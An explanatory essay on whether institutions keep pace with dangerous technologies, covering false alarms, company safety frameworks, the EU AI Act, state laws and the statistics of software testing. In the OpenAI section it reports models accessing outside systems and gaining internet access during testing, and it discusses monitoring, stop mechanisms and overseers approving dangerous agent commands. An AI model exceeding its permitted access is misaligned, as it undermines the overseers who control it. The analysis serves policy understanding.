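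The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do damage. In January 1976 a new flu virus made 12 soldiers ill at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one of 1918, which had killed tens of millions. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, explaining, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease.

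The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a plant disease returned. Neither the maize nor the vaccine decision restricted a technology, so only two of the four are the kind of mistake that opponents of AI regulation usually fear.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had called many uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Some of their verdicts do look generous to the regulators, such as counting the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk though the FDA considers it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but doubt that this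 would change the overall result.

The undecided group is so large that it could change the result a good deal. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one case in eight was a false alarm. If all 32 undecided risks proved harmless, and authorities had acted on all of them, there would be 36 false alarms among 64 cases, which is more than half. The true share is probably well below that, but the study does not show how far below.

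The definition also leaves out the most common complaint about regulation, that a rule costs too much for the small but real risk it reduces. The researchers began with cases that critics had complained about, so four in 88 is not the rate of false alarms among regulations generally. Their study does show that most of the critics' favourite examples were poor ones.

Even a reliable rate would not settle when to act, because mistakes differ in cost. Kaivanto (2025) argues that moderate versions of the "precautionary principle" and the rival "innovation principle" are compatible, since both require regulators to count the costs of wrongly blocking a technology and of wrongly allowing it. Suppose wrongly allowing a technology would cost 20 times as much as wrongly blocking it. If p is the probability that the danger is real, blocking it is cheaper on average when

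20p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A regulator who follows this rule will sometimes raise false alarms 19 times out of 20 and still be right to act. The hard part with AI is that people disagree enormously about both the probability and the costs.

### How people apply this history to AI

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that since 1945 it has been able to destroy itself. Societies usually learn to manage risks by trial and error, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Ord estimated a one in six chance that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects within a century, with AI as the largest single source of risk. To show how little people spend on prevention, he pointed out that the office supporting the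 treaty against biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he wrote that people had so far won by learning from mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire and the seat belt after the car. He argued that with nuclear weapons or AI more capable than people, a single mistake could be too many, so the safety work has to come first.

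Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a related case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it. He attributes weak control mostly to money, because AI is such a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, that even simple restraints meet fierce resistance. He also warns that rules for fast-changing technologies often backfire, and says Anthropic's own voluntary rules have repeatedly proved too rigid. He therefore wants laws that start with disclosure and become stricter if the evidence of danger grows. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for such remedies than for its warnings. Anthropic would have to follow these laws, but it also profits from AI and would suffer from tougher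 ones.

The common argument is that effective control usually comes after serious harm, and that people have recovered because each harm was limited. On this view, control of AI has to come before serious harm, because AI's worst failures may not be limited.

The four successes are weak evidence against the first step. The 1938 drug law and the reporting of near misses in the air both followed deaths, and the ozone treaty followed the discovery of the ozone hole. Asilomar came before any harm, but the danger turned out to be small. Thalidomide is the best counterexample. The 1938 law was passed after another drug killed about 100 people, and it later kept the much more widely harmful thalidomide off the American market, so institutions can use a small disaster to prevent a larger one.

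The third step matters most to the argument, and history cannot establish it. It depends on what AI systems will be able to do and how well people can stop them. Someone who expects AI failures to resemble a deleted database can accept the first two steps and still conclude that people will learn from their mistakes as usual. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, hold roughly this view.

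Amodei himself doubts that reassuring precedents apply to AI. Workers have always found new jobs after machines took their old ones, but he thinks AI may be different because it is faster and covers a much wider range of human abilities. Critics can use the same reasoning to dismiss the alarming precedents. Amodei could reasonably answer that speed and breadth make every kind of adjustment harder, but then his argument rests on those features and the precedents only illustrate it. His closing hope, that humanity tends to find the strength it needs "seemingly at the last minute", is weaker still, because only survivors can look back on a narrow escape, so narrow escapes will always seem to be the rule.

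### What can eight cases show?

The four slow cases and the four successes cannot show how often institutions keep up. Even if the eight were a random sample of all dangerous technologies, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 16% to 84%. They are not a random sample, because writers choose cases with a clear story and either many victims or a famous rescue. A collection of failures such as *Late lessons* would read much the same whether institutions had handled 90 hazards out of 100 in time or ten.

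A fairer test would start with warnings instead of disasters. Researchers could list every technology that experts called dangerous in, say, 1970, and trace what happened to each. The list would include false alarms and problems that officials fixed with little publicity.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Governments restricted profitable ozone-depleting products before scientists had full proof, so it is false that institutions always wait until the evidence is beyond dispute. Aviation institutions improved safety for half a century while the technology changed, though the 737 MAX shows that even a good system can weaken. Cases can also suggest why control worked, and we can check whether AI has the same features.

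| Feature | Case where it mattered | How AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | CFCs | A few companies build the strongest models, but anyone can run models with published weights |
| A safer substitute | CFCs | Nothing does all the same work, though a less powerful agent is enough for many tasks |
| A check before sale | Medicines, airliners | Possible for new models, but companies use them internally before release |
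| Harm that outsiders can see | Airliners | Obvious for a deleted database, hard to see for subtle errors in research |
| Little money at stake | Recombinant DNA | The opposite |
| Regulators who rely on the company's experts | 737 MAX | Very similar |

The money at stake is the most worrying difference from the successes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Many thousands of people signed it, far more than Berg's eleven, but no leading company announced a pause. Berg's group was asking colleagues to delay experiments, while the 2023 signatories were asking competing companies to give up a lead when each had reason to fear that the others would carry on.

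Aviation's near-miss reporting looks like the easiest success to copy. AI agents already log their actions, so a company often has a better record of an averted accident than a pilot could give from memory. But the company may fear lawsuits or bad publicity if it shares its logs. American aviation dealt with a similar fear by sending the reports to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone.

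## Are laws and company safety rules keeping pace with AI?

AI has already reached three of the four milestones used to measure how long institutions took to control boilers, leaded petrol, asbestos and nuclear weapons: wide use, a first credible warning and a first rule. People can reasonably disagree about the dates. Wide use began in late 2022 if we count chatbots, or in 2025 if we count AI agents. The first credible warning could be Wiener's in 1960 or one as late as 2025. The first rule came in September 2023 if a company's own rules count, or in August 2024, when the European Union's AI Act entered into force, if only laws count.

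The fourth date, for the first rule proven to reduce harm, is still missing because nobody has measured a fall in harm from AI and shown that a rule caused it. This isn't surprising after only three years, and it doesn't mean the rules have failed. But the first federal boiler law in the United States had no measurable effect either, so having an early rule isn't very reassuring by itself. What the rules require, and whether companies follow them when doing so is expensive, matters more.

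### How a frontier safety framework works

The companies that build the most capable AI models wrote the first rules for them. These published rules, called frontier safety frameworks, link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

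Anthropic's rule on weapons, for example, sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Staff test new models for this ability. If a model may have it, Anthropic has to add filters that block dangerous answers, pay outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and guard the model more closely against theft. Anthropic took these steps for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it wasn't sure the model had reached the threshold.

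A framework also needs a rule for what a company will do if its safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic's original commitment in 2023, quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

Anthropic has made its testing for dangerous AI models less mechanical. At first it planned to test every three months, with a buffer meant to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in computing away from danger. A year later it reported that it had finished one round three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and could not predict the buffer with confidence. It lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the preset tests with a written argument that a model is far enough from the danger threshold.

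This was a sensible change, since a fixed test can go out of date within months. But it leaves more to the judgement of people whose employer wants to release the model. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

### The promise to stop

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026), and dropped the promise to pause. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the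 least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve.

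OpenAI made a similar exception earlier, in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that year that its use of the rules might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single AI company can slow down without help from regulators.

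Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The second view goes too far, because the new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months and outside review of some of these reports. But the critics are right to object that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Such a promise is only useful if it holds when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for withdrawing it.

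### How Anthropic met its threshold for faster progress

The threshold for automated AI research soon became the most important one. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace.

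Anthropic revised this definition in both April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version clarified what happens if AI doubles the pace of research while a decline in other sources of progress would have halved it. The threshold isn't met because the overall pace stays the same, even though half of all progress now depends on AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect progress that accelerates itself.

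METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of their report. METR took no payment. The staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

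METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which makes the threshold a close call. Anthropic's policy requires progress to be double both the earlier rate and the rate expected without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.2, so progress was only 1.6 times the rate expected without it. People who read the same evidence can still disagree. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

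Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make oversight harder at every other company too. But a company with valuable trade secrets would say the same thing in any case. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and describe roughly what they covered.

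Anthropic had given a less alarming account in the public version of its August risk report, which said that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). That is less than 2, but few readers of the public version would have guessed that it was so close. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

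Outside reviewers have criticised Anthropic's reports before, though on terms that the company set. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

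Anthropic made the announcement in its prospectus for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the document. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covered a single model while the prospectus considered future models and the company's overall progress.

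It was reasonable to act on a forecast, because benchmarks show how fast research was going some months earlier. A company that waited for them to show that the pace had doubled would necessarily act late. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and its redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company instead plans substantial measures to supervise the faster research. It intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and misconduct by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and internal red teaming that finds more weaknesses than all its paid outside testers combined. If Anthropic heavily redacts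 a risk report on a model past the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must see an almost complete version and comment on it publicly.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test in July. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release.

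OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and extended its AI monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored.

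A month later a research model gained limited internet access anyway. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

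Those 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If those times still apply, an hour could pass before anyone gives the order. The new system is valuable because it shows that OpenAI can stop its models quickly, but it does little to solve Wiener's other problem, knowing when to stop them.

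Still, OpenAI twice interrupted some of its most valuable work when its safeguards looked inadequate, which is what frontier safety frameworks are for. Anthropic decided not to pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Both companies may have been right, since their models and problems differed, but each made the decision for itself.

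### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law does require human oversight, but only for some AI systems and not yet. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. The maker has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

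- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

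Article 14 describes a supervisor's job well, and its mention of automation bias shows that legislators knew reviewers get tired and careless. But it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers could see each command and refuse it, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. A company could therefore give its overseers much of what Article 14 asks for and still have poor oversight.

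Many agents will also fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that a system is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A coding agent in an online shop probably meets neither condition. The researchers also argue that the Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after it goes on sale, which is less plausible for an agent that plans its own steps and picks its own tools.

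The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well before companies sold agents widely. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 in the listed areas and from August 2027 for regulated products. In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to a delay that moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Article 14 will apply, at the earliest, more than six and a half years after the proposal. At recent rates, agents' time horizons could grow roughly fivefold or more during the 16-month delay for the listed areas.

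The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, are more relevant to powerful agents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and Gardhouse and colleagues write that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. They worry that companies have too much influence over such codes and standards, and that governments will struggle to pay for the expertise to enforce them.

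### State laws and Congress

US states have moved first. California's SB 53, the country's first law on the safety of frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law also requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the full duties. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar aims and is due to take effect in January 2027.

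SB 53 makes companies legally responsible for keeping safety promises they write themselves, which gives them a reason to keep those promises modest and put more ambitious ones in other documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The legal framework also covers models that a company uses only internally less fully. OpenAI writes that its Frontier Governance Framework applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around oversight. The Hugging Face incident and the acceleration at Anthropic both happened inside the companies.

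Older, more general laws have constrained AI companies more than one might expect. When OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure, it needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when deciding on safety and security. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety. No court has ruled on these claims, but the state sued about four months after the Hugging Face incident, which is quick by the standards of this history. Anthropic's announcement about its threshold appeared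 in a share prospectus, where misleading statements can be very expensive.

Lawsuits still come after the harm, and Blycha and colleagues argue that courts are much too slow to govern AI agents. They propose registering each agent to a person or company responsible for it and having software check its legal permissions before every action. This would keep up with agents better than courts do, but they are promoting their own design, which has not yet been proven in practice. It would also work best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, and less well for negligence, which depends on circumstances that no one can list in advance.

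Congress may now become more active. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). The AI policy publication Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto, and in December 2025 he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress can issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and Mowshowitz suggests using one to obtain METR's full report on Anthropic, which would let elected officials see evidence that the public cannot.

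### Did the rules come early, or are they too weak?

Rules for AI came unusually early compared with those for other dangerous technologies. The EU proposed its law before chatbots became popular, and Anthropic published its first framework less than a year after they did. There had been no known AI disaster comparable to the steamboat explosions of 1838 or the poisoned medicine of 1937. Companies have also followed their rules even when doing so was burdensome, as Anthropic did when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did when it paused. Some of the rules' looseness is deliberate. Anthropic changed its policy four times between April and July 2026, and if a legislature had written a definition of automated research into law in 2023, it would probably have chosen the wrong one.

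Critics can answer that flexibility has mostly favoured the companies. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise had ever forced it to stop, and Europe postponed Article 14 before it had applied to anyone. Competition explains Anthropic's change better than the speed of technology does. The company says that it cannot reasonably stop alone, and that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. This is the usual weakness of soft law, which works best where following it requires little sacrifice.

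The critics have the stronger case on the most serious risks. Laws now make AI companies disclose much more than the makers of leaded petrol or asbestos ever had to, and these laws came quickly. But when a company's own research becomes dangerous, the decision to slow down still rests almost entirely with the company. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can make that decision well, but OpenAI might not do so with a rival a month ahead, and other companies might not do so at all.

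Better evidence may come from California, which from January 2027 must publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that companies report, without naming the companies. The number of reported incidents may well rise at first as companies learn what to report, so it could be several years before anyone can use it to fill in the fourth date.

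## What can testing prove about safety?

Company and government rules for AI depend heavily on tests. Anthropic decides which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do, and OpenAI has its strongest models test the barriers around its research systems. AI is also making many kinds of testing cheaper, so some people hope that oversight can catch up by finding faults faster. That depends on what a test result shows, which software engineers have studied for half a century.

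The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. A passed test proves only that the program worked on that one input. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay about this remark, points out that Dijkstra allowed an exception for programs with a small, finite set of inputs, because testers can try them all. A program that takes one whole number from 0 to 255 needs only 256 tests. But if it takes two 32-bit numbers, a common size, it has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. An AI agent's input can include whole documents and everything on a computer, so testers can try only a tiny share of the possibilities.

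### The rule of three

Testers can still use a sample to put a limit on how often a system fails. Suppose an agent fails at random on a share p of its tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run lets us rule out large values of p. By convention, we rule out any value that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

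(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If customers use the agent ten million times a day, it could still fail about 3,000 times a day. The true number might be zero, but we can't determine that from the test. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million test tasks without a failure.

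The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The online shop's coding agent could pass 10,000 tests in which the settings file always points to a test database, then erase the live database on its first day in deployment.

Testing is even less useful against attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random. Someone who has found a fault can trigger it every time, even if ordinary use might trigger it only once in ten billion runs.

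### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

The American limit for airliners is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that an airliner meets this limit would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft.

In 1993, two pairs of researchers examined whether there was a way around this problem for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

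The two NASA engineers looked at two possible shortcuts. In the first, testers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input was 98% after testers had removed one bug and less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once they had removed 23, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

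The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. AI monitors that share a model can also fail together.

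Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test time falls to 16 days. Testers still have to know whether each answer is right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead us to expect. If a program has run for T hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

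T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only one chance in eleven of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, we would first have to watch it run that long without failing.

Other evidence helps, but not enough to prove that a system is safe. If a company's methods have produced extremely reliable software in all ten of its earlier projects, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that its next project will be as reliable. A mathematical proof can rule out some faults completely, but only in a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters.

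Some complex software turns out to be extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this from running many switches for years, and Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could be justifiably confident in a system before it had that kind of record.

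Later engineers have been somewhat more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he accepted that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. He also argued that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

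Testing therefore works well for moderate failure rates. A developer can show that an agent mishandles fewer than one email in 10,000, which may be good enough for email. Testing alone can't show that a model will not cause a catastrophe in ten billion uses.

### Why testing has diminishing returns

Testing also lets people fix the bugs they find, but the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix improves the program less. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

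Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a report published by Cambridge University in 1999, explained this pattern mathematically. Suppose a bug causes failures at a rate ε. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−εt), so frequent bugs disappear quickly and rare ones hardly at all. In a large program that people have tested for a while, the number of bugs with a rate close to ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, which means that there are many more rare bugs than frequent ones. Adding up the failures from all the bugs that remain gives

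failure rate = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

where k is a constant for the program. The failure rate falls only in proportion to the time spent testing. If 1,000 hours of testing bring a program down to one failure a week, getting to one failure in ten weeks takes 10,000 hours, and one in a hundred weeks takes 100,000. The model also implies that every tenfold increase in testing uncovers about the same number of bugs, so a steady supply of discoveries does not mean that testers are close to the end.

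Under the k/t formula, an AI tool that does 100 times as much testing in a year could cut the failure rate to a hundredth of what it would otherwise have been, as long as someone fixes the bugs it finds.

But the tests cover only the parts of a program that the tester thinks to try. Brady and colleagues note that when one team passes software it has tested to another, the new team often finds important bugs quickly. When a new kind of tester, such as an AI model, suddenly finds many bugs, it may only be testing parts that nobody had tested before, and the software hasn't necessarily become worse.

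### Anderson's attacker and defender

Ross Anderson used the same statistics in 2001 to explain why attackers have an advantage. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find about 100,000. (Anderson's example used 10 million hours, which would find only about 10,000 at these rates.) If both search at random, the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is about 10%.

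The defender has worked 100,000 times as hard and will probably still lose, because the attacker needs only one bug that the defender missed. If both continue for ten years, the defender will have found about 63% of the bugs, but the attacker will have found three or four that the defender hasn't.

Most bugs are no use to an attacker, so Anderson supposed that only 1% of them affect security. The attacker would then need about 100 volunteers to keep finding one such bug a year, which is still far less work than the defender does. He saw more promise in measures that don't depend on finding bugs one by one. A new compiler might remove a whole class of bugs at once, or designers could make the security-critical part of the program small enough to check thoroughly. Keeping the live database's password from the shop's agent is a similar measure.

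The 10% figure depends on both sides searching at random, but people tend to find some of the same bugs. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. If people chose at random from a million bugs, a few thousand discoveries would include hardly any duplicates. Some bugs must therefore be much easier to find than others, and a defender who removes those first will block more attacks than Anderson's example suggests. If attackers and defenders use the same AI models, their discoveries will probably overlap even more.

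### Do security flaws run out?

Finding a flaw can also do harm. When a company publishes a patch, it tells attackers that the flaw exists, and many users take weeks or months to install the patch. In 2004 this led Eric Rescorla to ask *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Let A be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, S the extra cost of secret attacks if an attacker finds the flaw first, and r the chance that an attacker would find it if the discoverer kept quiet. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

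r × (A + S) > A

If secret attacks would do half as much damage as public ones, r has to be above two thirds. If r is only 12.7%, the rediscovery rate, secret attacks would have to do almost seven times as much damage as public ones. That rate may be a poor guide to r, though, because attackers have good reason not to report what they find.

Rescorla also checked whether vulnerabilities were running out by examining how often people found new ones in particular versions of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He saw no clear decline as the systems aged. Even when he analysed a larger set of flaws in a way that exaggerated any decline, people took at least two and a half years to find half of them. He concluded that the data did not show enough improvement in security to justify the effort of finding vulnerabilities.

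Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied that this database was too unreliable for the purpose. It often gave the wrong date for when a flaw had entered a program, and its discovery dates could be off by months. Ozment also used Microsoft's patch announcements to show that different people often found the same flaw within a fairly short time.

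In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter then collected better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They searched its code history by hand to find when each flaw had appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws.

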